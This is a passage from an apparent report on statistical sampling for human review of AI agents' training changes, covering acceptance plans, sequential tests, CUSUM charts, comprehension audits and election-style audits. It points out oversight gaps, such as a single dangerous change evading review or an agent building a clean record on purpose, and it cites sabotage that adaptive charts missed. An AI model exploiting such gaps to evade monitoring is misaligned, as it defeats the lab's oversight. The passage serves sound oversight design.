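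To design a plan, the lab chooses the AQL, the LTPD and both risks, then has a computer search for the n and c that come closest to meeting them. A steeper curve requires a larger sample. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a lot of 500 with an AQL of 5%, an LTPD of 15% and a consumer's risk of 20% requires 51 inspections. Lowering the LTPD to 8% raises that to 226, nearly half the lot.

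The sample size an inspector needs depends little on the size of the lot. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains ready-made plans for the Bell telephone system. An inspector who allows no faults in the sample needs 410 items from a lot of 2,000, and 455 from a lot of 10,000, to keep the consumer's risk at 10% for lots that are 0.5% faulty. So if the invented lab's agents doubled their output, 250 reviews would still measure the fault rate about as well as before. But each change would be half as likely to be read, and that probability is what matters for catching a rare dangerous change.

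### Taking a second sample

A lab can often save reviews by splitting its sample in two. It reviews a first batch, accepts the lot if there are very few faults and rejects it if there are many. If the result is in between, it reviews a second batch and decides on the combined total. This is called double sampling. Other tests take the idea further by letting the lab stop after any review.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* compares the two approaches for a lot of 1,000. The single plan inspects 134 items and allows three faults. The double plan starts with 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is faulty and rejects it if four or more are. After two or three faults, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is at most four. Both plans accept a lot with 5% faults about 7.8% of the time, and the double plan is slightly kinder to good lots, accepting 98.1% of those with 1%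 faults against 96.6%. The average number of inspections is

88 + 88 × P(two or three faults in the first batch),

which is about 106 when 1% of the lot is faulty and about 131 when 3% is. The saving is largest for lots that are clearly good or clearly bad, because the first batch usually settles those.

Dodge and Romig put the saving at more than 10% in most practical cases and up to half in some. They also warned that interrupting work to fetch a second sample often cancels out the saving, and observed that people tend to like double sampling simply because it gives each lot a "second chance". For a training run, the main added drawback is delay, since the run must wait while reviewers read the second batch.

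Double sampling plans with small samples need few inspections, but they can often pass lots with many faults. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) covers lots of 401 to 10,000 items with a first sample of 34. The lot passes if none of the 34 is faulty and fails if four or more are. Otherwise the inspector checks 34 more and passes the lot if the two samples contain at most three faulty items in total. The plan has about a 90% chance of rejecting a lot with 10% faults, as intended. But if the invented lab used it, a week with 250 faulty changes (5%) would pass about 57% of the time.

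### A limit on the average share of faults that get through

The risks so far apply to a single lot. Dodge and Romig also wanted to limit the average share of faults left after inspection, whatever the quality of the incoming product. They did this by requiring the inspector to check every remaining item in a rejected lot and repair or replace all the bad ones.

A rejected lot then leaves inspection with no faults. An accepted lot of N items leaves with faults only in the N − n items that nobody read, which is p × (N − n) faults on average. If the plan accepts lots with probability P, the average share of faults going out is

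AOQ = P × p × (N − n)/N,

where AOQ stands for average outgoing quality. NIST calculates it for the 52-item plan and lots of 10,000. When 1% of incoming items are faulty, 0.99% of outgoing items are, because the plan rejects almost nothing. At 3% incoming, outgoing faults are 2.78%. They peak at 3.72% when 6% of incoming items are faulty, then fall to 1.38% at 12%, because by then most lots get a full inspection. The peak is the average outgoing quality limit, or AOQL. Under this rule the long-run average can't be worse than that, even if the supplier's quality collapses.

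Full inspections make the limit hold, but they take a lot of work. With NIST's plan, the inspector checks an average of 70 items per lot when 1% are faulty, 753 when 3% are, and 3,836 when 6% are.

For the invented lab's plan, the AOQL is about 1.2%, reached when about 1.7% of incoming changes are faulty. At that rate the plan rejects about 27% of weeks, and reading all 5,000 changes in those weeks brings the average to roughly 1,500 reviews a week. The lab has only 250, so it can't claim the limit. Discarding the changes from rejected weeks or having the agents redo them may well be sensible, but neither provides the same guarantee. If the agents always produce 5% faults, the plan rejects about 99 weeks in 100, and about 5% of the unread changes in the week that passes are still faulty. Redone work will have the same fault rate unless someone has fixed the cause.

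A current standard from ASTM, an international standards organisation, keeps the condition that inspectors remove every defective item from rejected lots. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. The limit applies to an average, so individual lots can exceed it. The lab's plan accepts 23% of weeks in which 3% of changes are faulty.

Dodge and Romig found that, in practice, the long-run average rarely exceeded half the limit. Full inspection of a rejected lot cost so much that factories had a strong reason to find the cause of the faults. A lab would benefit in the same way only if rejected lots burdened the people who can improve the agents, since they would have little reason to act if the burden fell on the reviewers instead.

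### What a limit on the share lets through

All of these plans control the share of faulty items. A plan with an AQL of 1% is designed to accept a lot in which 1% of items are faulty, and 1% of 5,000 changes is 50. The invented lab's plan accepts such a week 96% of the time. On average, its reviewers find 2.5 of the 50 bad changes, and more than 47 enter the training run.

The lab may be able to tolerate the 47 faults and watch the trend if they are ordinary ones that each waste a few hours of computing time. But under the plan, a broken progress bar and a reward function that teaches deception each count as one fault, so a week with one of each easily passes.

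The inventors of these plans said they were not meant for dangers of that kind. Dodge and Romig intended their tables for cases where inspection is not meant to ensure that every piece conforms, and wrote that vital characteristics might not be suitable for sampling at all. Broussalian and colleagues considered the existing sampling schemes inappropriate for checking compliance with safety standards, since most were devised for military purchasing, but thought individual plans could be used to build better ones. They also noted that any scheme, even testing every item, will let some bad items through.

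### The chance of catching a rare change

For dangerous changes, the lab needs to know how likely the sample is to include at least one of them. Suppose that d of the N changes are dangerous and the lab reads n at random. The first dangerous change escapes review with probability (N − n)/N, which for the invented lab is 4,750/5,000, or 95%. Given that it escaped, the second escapes with probability 4,749/4,999, which is almost the same, and so on. Multiplying d of these fractions gives the probability that all of them escape, so

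P(at least one in the sample) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵈ.

To find the sample size for a given detection probability C, set the right-hand side equal to C and solve for n:

n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − C)^(1/d)).

| Dangerous changes among 5,000 | Chance that 250 reviews include at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4,750 |
| 2 | 10% | about 3,880 |
| 5 | 23% | about 2,250 |
| 10 | 40% | about 1,300 |
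| 20 | 64% | about 700 |
| 50 | 92% | about 290 |

With 250 reviews, the lab will probably notice a problem that affects 50 changes but will almost certainly miss one that affects a single change. To have a 95% chance of reading a single dangerous change, the lab would need to read 95% of all the changes. Even with ten dangerous changes, it would need more than five times its review capacity to have a 95% chance of reading at least one.

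The formula doesn't require the dangerous changes to be independent or evenly spread. One agent could have written all ten on the same afternoon, and a random sample from the whole week would still include at least one of them 40% of the time. (An adversary can't lower that figure by choosing where to put them, but can choose to make only one.)

If a batch contains ten bad changes and the sample includes only one of them, the other nine remain uninspected, so finding even one should stop the run.

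### Plans that allow no faults

When faults are serious, the obvious choice is to set c at zero, so that reviewers reject the lot if they find a single bad change in the sample. Such zero-acceptance plans are simple and need the smallest sample for a given consumer's risk. They also spare reviewers the awkwardness of approving a lot in which they have just found something dangerous.

Zero-acceptance plans, which allow no faults in the sample, reject many good lots. Dodge and Romig compare seven plans for a lot of 1,000, all with a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 3% faulty. The zero-acceptance plan samples only 75 items, but if the factory's usual fault rate is 0.45%, it rejects 28.7% of ordinary lots. Because every rejected lot is then inspected in full, the plan averages 340 inspections per lot. A plan that samples 170 items and allows two faults rejects 4.2% of ordinary lots and averages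 205 inspections, the lowest of the seven.

If the invented lab applied a zero-acceptance rule to every kind of fault, it would hold up almost every training run, because at a 2% fault rate a sample of 250 has less than a 1% chance of being clean. It would be better to count ordinary faults and dangerous changes separately in the same reviews. The lab could allow five ordinary faults but reject the lot after a single dangerous change. The rule for dangerous changes needs no extra reviews and would rarely hold up a run without good reason, but it still accepts 95% of the weeks that contain exactly one dangerous change.

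### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose all 250 reviews come back clean. If a share p of changes were bad, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰. To find the largest p that the result leaves reasonably possible, set this probability to 5% and solve. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 250 × p ≈ 3. In general,

p ≈ 3/n.

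Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 clean reviews, it gives an upper limit of 1.2% at 95% confidence, or 60 bad changes in the week's 5,000. Allowing for the finite size of the lot lowers the limit to about 58, the largest number of bad changes, d, for which 0.95ᵈ is at least 5%. At 90% confidence, the 445-item plan that Dodge and Romig list for lots of up to 5,000 would lower the limit to 25.

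After a year without finding a fault, the lab has 13,000 clean reviews, and the rule of three puts the fault rate below about 0.023%. But the year also produced 260,000 changes, and 0.023% of those is about 60. That is the same number of bad changes that could have escaped after one week, because the lab still read only 5% of the changes. The longer record is much better evidence about the agents' average rate, but it does not show that fewer than 58 dangerous changes got through.

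### Adding what the lab already knows

Ninety-five per cent confidence means that if a lot contained more than 58 bad changes, a sample would be clean less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the lot contains 58 or fewer. To calculate that probability, the lab needs a prior, which states how likely it considered each number of bad changes before the review. It can then use Bayes' rule to update the prior with the sample result.

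For a single dangerous change, the adjustment is tiny. Suppose the lab believes that about one week in 50 contains exactly one and the others contain none. After a clean sample, the probability for that week falls from 2% to

(0.02 × 0.95)/(0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98) ≈ 1.9%.

Nearly all of the lab's confidence that the week is safe was there before anyone read a change.

A prior adds more when it is based on real experience. Suppose one lab starts by treating every fault rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 250 clean reviews, it should estimate the rate at 1/252, which implies about 19 bad changes among the 4,750 it did not read. A second lab starts from the same prior but already has 10,000 clean reviews of similar changes. After the same 250 reviews, it should expect about 0.5 bad changes among the 4,750. Both labs have used Bayes' rule correctly, and almost all of the difference between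 their estimates comes from the earlier reviews.

Those earlier reviews count only if they come from the same process. The invented lab would need 40 weeks to collect 10,000 of them, and would probably replace the model behind its agents at least once in that time. It would make sense to discount the old record after each upgrade, but that makes the estimate much less reassuring. At the other extreme, by Mood's theorem, a lab that felt certain of its fault rate would learn nothing about the unread changes from a sample.

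For dangerous changes, most labs would have no comparable record, so the prior is largely a guess. Writing the prior down is still useful because it shows colleagues how much of a safety claim comes from the sample and how much from belief. Dodge and Romig avoided this problem by using the sample only to decide what the inspector does next, not to estimate the lot's quality. Their guarantees come from following the same rules repeatedly.

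### Sampling what people understand

Random sampling is good at finding common failures. One important failure that may be common in AI research is that the people responsible for a piece of work no longer understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this with comprehension audits. An auditor selects a contribution, such as a new training recipe, a dataset or a completed experiment, and has the people who directed it explain it in a meeting. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits (saved edits) across many pull requests, so one audit can cover far more work than one code review.

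The auditors study the contribution before telling anyone, then call a meeting at short notice. It lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. They need to understand thoroughly the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. The team passes if at least one person can answer adequately about each important aspect.

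The audit measures understanding, so a flawed contribution can pass. In one of the proposal's invented cases, an engineer sees a test score swing by six points, reruns the test with a new random seed and reports only the second result. The engineer can describe what happened but can't justify excluding the first run. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the mistake was in scientific judgement. In the other case, with the faulty script that promoted aborted runs, the team explains the overall design well, but it fails after a follow-up question reveals that the lead believes the script excludes those runs. Reading a sample of changes might have caught either problem, but it would not have shown whether anyone understood the work.

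After a failed audit, no system that depends on the contribution can be released, even internally, until the team has filled the gap and the auditors have verified it. If the team does not meet by the deadline, the same restrictions apply until it does. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails in a critical system, loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions usually stay in place during the appeal.

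Bodkin and colleagues use the same reasoning as for a zero-acceptance plan to decide how many audits are enough. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that k random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

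If 25% of a lab's contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits in a quarter are almost certain to find at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, the same certainty takes 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues would rely more on warning signs, such as a team that merges more work while commenting on less of it.

These figures assume that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent, and neither is likely to be quite true. Under the proposal, auditors have wide discretion over what to examine and choose only a portion of audits at random, so the table describes only that portion. Failures also probably cluster, since a team that has stopped reading its agents' work may fail on everything it produces. Random selection across the whole lab still works reasonably well when failures cluster, but taking several contributions from each of a few teams doesn't. In the extreme case where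 each team either always passes or always fails, 17 audits spread over five teams amount to only five independent observations, and the chance of detecting a 25% failure rate drops from 99% to 76%.

Teams might also try to cram for the meeting. The short notice is meant to prevent this, and auditors can ask follow-up questions and look for records showing that the team understood the work when it approved it. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people pay more attention. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. To avoid scapegoating individuals, they would hold the whole team responsible and bar managers from using a failure in anyone's performance review.

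Keeping auditors independent is harder. An auditor who depends on a lab for income or access has a reason to pass it. Bodkin and colleagues propose an oversight board and, ideally, mandatory external audits by a firm the lab doesn't choose. That would help a great deal, but no such mandate exists, and they acknowledge that today's evaluators mostly rely on labs' voluntary cooperation. Competition creates a similar pressure, because a lab trying to keep up with its rivals can weaken any audit it adopted voluntarily.

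A more basic objection is that humans may not need to understand the work if other AI systems can check it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so human understanding should remain a requirement until someone does. That seems right for now, but it doesn't show that comprehension audits would catch dangers that AI reviewers miss.

No lab has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two external auditors would spend about 1,000 hours in total, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and lab staff would spend about 150 hours. The auditors would grade each team independently before comparing notes, with a target of 90% agreement. If they found no failures and few gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work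 or the questions were too easy. Even with perfect questions, 22 audits without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 13%, at 95% confidence.

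## Testing as reviews come in

A fixed plan requires a lab to finish all its reviews before it decides. If eight of the first 60 changes are faulty, reviewers following the plan must still read another 190, even though the lot has already failed. A sequential test updates after every review and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Related methods let a lab monitor its agents for months without a planned end, or relax inspection after a good record.

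### Wald's test, one review at a time

The best-known sequential test is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The lab picks a fault rate it can tolerate and one it can't, then tracks how much better the second rate fits the results than the first.

Suppose the invented lab tolerates a fault rate of 0.5% and considers 2% intolerable. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a lot at the tolerable rate and a 10% risk of accepting one at the intolerable rate. As before, assume that reviewers recognise every bad change they read. The test then works like this:

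1. The lab puts the closed lot in random order, and reviewers work down the list. The ratio starts at 1.
2. After a faulty change, the lab multiplies the ratio by 0.02/0.005 = 4, because a fault is four times as likely at the intolerable rate.
3. After a sound change, it multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985.
4. If the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18, the lab rejects the lot. If it falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105, the lab accepts. Otherwise reviewers read the next change.

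The two limits follow from the risks. Any run of results that ends in rejection is at least 18 times as likely at the 2% rate as at the 0.5% rate. So if the test rejects 90% of lots at the 2% rate, it can reject at most 90%/18 = 5% of lots at the 0.5% rate. The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

Nobody has to calculate the ratio during the reviews. *An Examination of the Performance of a Natural Truncation Point* (Lewis, 1992), a thesis on these plans, describes the chart Wald designed for inspectors, with two parallel lines that mark when to accept and when to reject. For the invented lab, the chart reduces to this table.

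| Faults found so far | Accept at review number | Reject if the faults all came within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | – |
| 1 | 241 | – |
| 2 | 333 | – |
| 3 | 425 | 86 reviews |
| 4 | 518 | 178 reviews |
| 5 | 610 | 271 reviews |

A clean lot passes after 149 reviews, and each fault found adds about 92 reviews before the lot can pass. The lab can't reject a lot until it has found at least three faults.

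Wald estimated the average number of reviews by dividing the average final value of the ratio's logarithm by its average change per review. At the good rate, the logarithm ends near −2.25 in 95% of lots and near 2.89 in the other 5%, which averages −1.994. Each review changes it by 0.005 × 1.386 − 0.995 × 0.0152 = −0.00818 on average, so the test takes about 1.994/0.00818 ≈ 244 reviews. The same calculation gives 185 at the bad rate. A fixed plan with nearly the same risks allows four faults and requires 400 reviews, far more than the lab's 250 per week.

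The average number of reviews is highest, at about 309, when 1.1% of changes are faulty, which falls between the two rates. Individual lots can take many more, and the test sets no upper limit. Lawler warns in the *Lot Acceptance Via Attributes Sampling (LAVAS) User's Guide* (1994), written for the US Army Missile Command, that inspectors might go through an entire lot without reaching a decision. Lawler also calls the administrative burden extremely high, though software removes most of it.

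In the invented lab, a lot at the good rate has about a 70% chance of passing by review 241, but more than a quarter of such lots would still be undecided when the week's 250 reviews ran out. The lab could keep the run waiting while reviewers continue the following week, or set a cut-off. Accepting undecided lots at the cut-off raises the risk of letting a bad one through, while rejecting them holds up more good ones. Lewis simulated a rule that rejects undecided lots at a cut-off calculated from the plan, and found that it kept both risks close to their intended values. Usually fewer than 15% of lots reached the cut-off. For the lab's plan, though, that cut-off would come well after 250 reviews.

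Early stopping also reduces the chance that any particular change is read. If the lab accepts after 149 clean reviews, each change had only a 3% chance of being read, down from 5%. The test saves reviews when the lab wants to know the fault rate, but a lab that also worries about rare dangerous changes should use the 101 saved reviews elsewhere, such as on critical changes.

### Why checking every week raises false alarms

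A lab often wants to follow one agent for months, not just judge a single lot. The false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test is guaranteed only for a single look, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the lab runs the test every week and raises an alarm when the result looks bad.

Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the lab tests each week's reviews separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If it instead tests all the reviews so far each time, the chance grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it still reaches roughly 14% after five equally spaced tests, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps testing this way is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

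False alarms are harmful because people start to ignore them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and wrongly approve an agent, because a manager who wants to approve it can keep adding reviews until the results look good, then stop.

### Evidence that stays valid at every check

Anytime-valid methods keep their stated error rates however often the lab checks the results and whenever it stops. Most use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

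The invented lab can bet against the hypothesis that its agents' fault rate is at most 0.5%. It starts with $1 and stakes everything on each review. A fault multiplies its money by 4, and a sound change multiplies it by 0.985, the same factors as in Wald's test. If the fault rate is exactly 0.5%, the average multiplier is

0.005 × (0.02/0.005) + 0.995 × (0.98/0.995) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1,

so the game is fair, and at any lower fault rate the lab loses money on average. A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that a fair game will ever turn $1 into $20 to one in 20. The lab can therefore check after every review, forever, and raise an alarm at $20 with at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this procedure is Wald's test without the lower limit, so it can keep collecting evidence against an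 agent but never formally accepts it.

A confidence sequence does the same for estimates. It gives a range for the fault rate after every review, with at least a 95% chance that every range contains the true value. These ranges are wider than standard intervals. After four weeks with five faults in 1,000 reviews, a standard 95% interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, while a simple confidence sequence that gives equal weight to all possible fault rates runs from 0.04% to 2.0%.

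If the lab knows when it will look at the results, a group sequential design is a better choice than an anytime-valid method. These designs, long used in clinical trials, schedule a few checks in advance and divide the permitted false-alarm risk among them. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, 2026) found in simulated trials that such a design was more likely than e-values to detect a real effect, but that e-values did better under continuous monitoring. A lab testing a new agent for exactly eight weeks should probably schedule its checks, while one that keeps monitoring indefinitely should use an anytime-valid method.

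Anytime-valid methods also let auditors choose what to read next based on what they have already found, which ordinary tests don't allow. Zhou and colleagues use this to look for groups of cases on which an AI system performs badly. They tried this approach on a system that extracts social information, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Across the experiments, some tests were conclusive after as few as 20 observations.

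An auditor at the invented lab could follow suspicions in the same way, for example by reading more reward functions after finding a bad one. But the experiments looked for groups that make up at least 5% of cases, which would be 250 of the week's changes. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a system can pass because the auditor looked in the wrong places.

### Catching a fault rate that has risen

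Continuous betting is slow to detect when a good agent turns bad. After a year of reviews at a 0.5% fault rate, the lab's $1 has shrunk to almost nothing. If the rate then rose to 2%, the lab would need about 8,300 more reviews, or 33 weeks, just to win back its original dollar.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, fixes this by never letting the score fall below its starting point. A long good record then can't build up credit that hides a later decline. For the same two fault rates, and with the numbers rounded, the rule is:

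- Add 91 points for each faulty change.
- Subtract one point for each sound change, but never go below zero.
- Raise an alarm when the score reaches 350.

At a fault rate of 0.5%, the score falls by an average of 0.54 points per review and stays near zero most of the time. At 2%, it rises by an average of 0.84 points per review. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

| Fault rate | Average reviews until an alarm | At 250 reviews a week |
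|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 38,000 | three years |
| 1% | about 2,100 | eight weeks |
| 2% | about 380 | a week and a half |

Suppose the lab replaces the model behind its agents, and the fault rate jumps from 0.5% to 2%. The chart will take about a week and a half to signal the increase. By then the agents will have proposed about 7,600 changes, including about 150 faulty ones, most of which will have gone through. For ordinary faults, that is a good result from reading 5% of the changes. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so the lab might lower it only for the first month after an upgrade.

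The fault rate can change for reasons other than an upgrade. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats monitoring deployed models as a search for such changes, also lists new kinds of requests, tools, sources of information, user feedback and policies as possible causes. A chart that runs continuously can catch unplanned changes.

### How these methods perform on AI agents

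Researchers have recently begun applying sequential tests to AI agents, mostly to judge individual tasks instead of training changes. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an update has made an agent worse. A fixed test needs about 109 trials to tell a 90% pass rate from 80% with the same 5% and 10% risks. *AgentAssay* gives the sequential test's average as 52 trials if the agent has not got worse and 34 if it has. Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases, so 34 looks too low, but a saving of about half is realistic.

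*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent while it works. A second model scores each step, and the method combines the scores into a running measure of whether the task is heading for failure. It sets the alarm threshold from earlier tasks with known outcomes. Across six datasets and three agents, it controlled false alarms better than other approaches and detected more failures. On one dataset, stopping unpromising tasks early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. The threshold is reliable only while new tasks resemble the earlier ones.

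That condition fails when a lab changes models. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used cumulative-sum alarms to detect agents that loop, repeat errors or drift from their goal. The monitor learns the pattern of healthy runs and adds up departures from it. When Dubey set it up on one model and moved it to another, it ranked failing runs above healthy ones only 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked them correctly 88.5% of the time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that cumulative-sum rules tuned on one model caught only six of 18 deteriorating conversations on a second model and one of 18 on a third.

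The invented lab's chart should be more reliable after a model upgrade because it counts human verdicts. The standard for a faulty reward function doesn't depend on which model wrote it, and the lab chose 0.5% as its tolerable rate instead of learning it from an old model's behaviour. The main weakness is that reviewers can miss mistakes, so if a new model's mistakes are harder to spot, the chart will show an improvement even if it makes just as many.

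A lab should keep its tolerable fault rate fixed and change it only by an explicit decision, because a rate recalculated from recent weeks would also adjust to a gradual rise in faults. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested fixed and moving limits on five simulated agents that shared information. A chart with fixed limits kept raising alarms as the agents legitimately learned new facts. Limits based on the latest 200 rounds avoided those alarms, but they also adapted to sabotage. The chart reacted clearly when one agent switched to giving useless answers over 10 rounds, but when the switch took 800 rounds, the readings stayed mostly within the limits while the other agents' accuracy steadily fell.

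### Inspection that loosens with a good record

Reading the same share of every agent's work seems wasteful when some agents have a much better record than others. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a continuous sampling plan for products that come off a factory line one by one. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row have no faults. They then check only a random fraction, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a fault.

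Suppose the invented lab reviews every change until 100 in a row are clean, then reviews a random 5%. If a share p of changes is faulty, the chance that 100 changes in a row are clean is q = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The full-inspection phase lasts (1 − q)/(p × q) changes on average, and the sampling phase lasts 1/(0.05 × p). At a fault rate of 0.5%, the phases average 130 and 4,000 changes. The lab reviews all 130 changes in the first phase and 200 of the 4,000 in the second, for a total of 330 out of 4,130, or 8%.

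At a 0.5% fault rate, the lab would need 400 reviews a week, more than the 250 it can do. At a 2% fault rate, it would have to review an average of 28% of changes, or about 1,420 a week. To stay within 250 reviews at the 0.5% rate, the lab would have to cut its sampling fraction from 5% to about 3%.

If reviewers recognise and repair every fault they read, Dodge's plan limits the faulty share of the changes that get through to a long-run average of about 1.5%, whatever the agents' fault rate. Like the similar limit for fixed plans, this is a limit on the average, and it still allows 75 faults a week.

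The 100 clean reviews are a fairly weak test. Agents with a 2% fault rate have a 13% chance of passing at each attempt, and because they can keep trying, they always pass eventually. And even an excellent record says little about one unusual change. A bad change that arrives during full inspection is certain to be read, but one that arrives just after the switch has only a 5% chance. Critical changes therefore shouldn't be in the plan. (An adversary might also build up a clean record on purpose.)

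Skip-lot sampling, another of Dodge's ideas, applies the same approach to whole lots. After, say, ten accepted weeks, the lab samples only one week in four, chosen at random. This saves factories money when setting up a test for each lot is expensive. For the invented lab, it would cut the average chance of reading any particular change to 1.25%, and three training runs in four would get no sampled review.

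Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues developed a method related to Dodge's plan in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026). An AI system gives each decision a confidence score. Humans audit every decision below a threshold and spot-check a random fraction of those above it. The threshold rises when a spot check finds an error, so humans audit more, and falls slightly when they find an error below it. Over time, the share of errors that escape auditing approaches a chosen target, such as 20%, even if the scores are poor or an adversary picks the sequence of decisions.

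The theorem allows the escaping share to differ from the target by up to (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the total number of faults, where γ is the spot-check rate and η sets how far the threshold moves. With both at 0.05, this margin is 40 divided by the number of faults. The invented lab has 100 faults a week at a 2% fault rate, so after ten weeks the margin is four percentage points. For a dangerous change that occurs once a year, the margin is too wide to guarantee anything. The method also assumes that auditors catch every fault in the changes they inspect, and it doesn't cap their workload. If the scores were no better than random, keeping the escaping share to 20% would mean auditing about 80% of all changes.

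### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

The US military's sampling standard and its civilian successors, including the ISO standard used in international trade, adjust inspection in smaller steps. They switch between three plans based on the supplier's recent record. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the plans for lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items with an acceptable quality level of 1.5%. The last two columns follow from the formula in the previous section.

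| Inspection | Sample | Faults allowed | Accepts a lot with 1.5% faulty | Accepts a lot with 4% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99% | 62% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 88% | 26% |
| Reduced (ISO version) | 50 | 3 | 99% | 86% |

A supplier starts on normal inspection. If two of five consecutive lots fail, the buyer moves to tightened inspection, then returns to normal after accepting five lots in a row. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting product until the supplier has fixed the cause. The ISO standard sets a stricter test for moving to reduced inspection. For the plans in the table, each lot that would have passed under the next stricter quality level adds three points to a score, and any other result resets it to zero. At 30 points, the buyer may switch to the reduced plan if production is steady. *Attribute Sampling Plans* stresses that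 both sides lose the promised protection if the buyer doesn't follow the switching rules.

A simpler scheme, quick switching, moves to the tightened plan after any rejected lot and back after any accepted one. It would suit the invented lab. Its usual plan reads 250 changes and allows five faults, and a tightened version could allow three. If P_N and P_T are the probabilities that the normal and tightened plans accept a lot, the long-run acceptance rate is

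P_T/((1 − P_N) + P_T).

Acceptance falls from 62% under the normal plan alone to 41% for weeks with 2% faults, but only from 96% to 95% for weeks with 1% faults. The lab gets this improvement without extra reviews, as long as the fault rate persists from week to week.

An agent's record with an old model is weak evidence about a new one, so a lab should return to normal inspection after every upgrade, even if the agent keeps its name. The invented lab reviews one lot a week, so it needs at least ten weeks to collect the ten good lots required for reduced inspection. If it upgrades its agents every couple of months, it will rarely qualify.

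### What election audits can guarantee

Risk-limiting election audits are sequential tests. After machines count the votes, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. They stop when the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and otherwise continue until they have counted every ballot. A 5% risk limit means that if the reported winner actually lost, there is at most a 5% chance that officials stop without discovering it.

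The simplest version is a form of Wald's test. Suppose the machines report a 60–40 result. The hypothesis to reject is that the reported winner at best tied. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the running ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The audit stops when the ratio reaches 20, the same limit as in the betting example. If the report is correct, the audit takes about 150 ballots on average, whether the election had 50,000 voters or five million. A 51–49 result takes about 15,000.

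The guarantee holds whatever made the count differ from the paper ballots, whether a software bug, a badly configured scanner or a hacked machine, because the audit compares the two. Officials commit to the results and to a list of all the ballots before they draw the sample, so nobody can arrange for only the sampled ballots to be correct. The audit does need a complete and trustworthy set of paper ballots.

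The invented lab can copy most of this procedure. It already closes the lot and logs every change before drawing the sample, so each change has the same chance of review whether its author was careless, unlucky or malicious. But the audit's strength also depends on the fact that only a large error can change the winner of an election. Suppose 5,000 people vote and the machines report 2,600 votes to 2,400. If the reported winner didn't really win, the machines must have misread at least 100 ballots. Officials who compare 250 random ballots with the machine's record of each one have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one of those errors.

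One training change may be enough to do harm, and 250 random reviews out of 5,000 changes have only a 5% chance of including it. Reviewing every change is also a weaker last resort than a full hand count in an election. Officials can count 5,000 ballots by hand in a day or so, and a ballot is usually easy to read. The invented lab would need 20 weeks to review 5,000 changes, and its reviewers would still miss some of the bad ones. With 250 reviews a week, the lab could offer an election-style guarantee against a harm that takes a hundred bad changes, but not against one that takes a single change.

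## Directing review with risk scores

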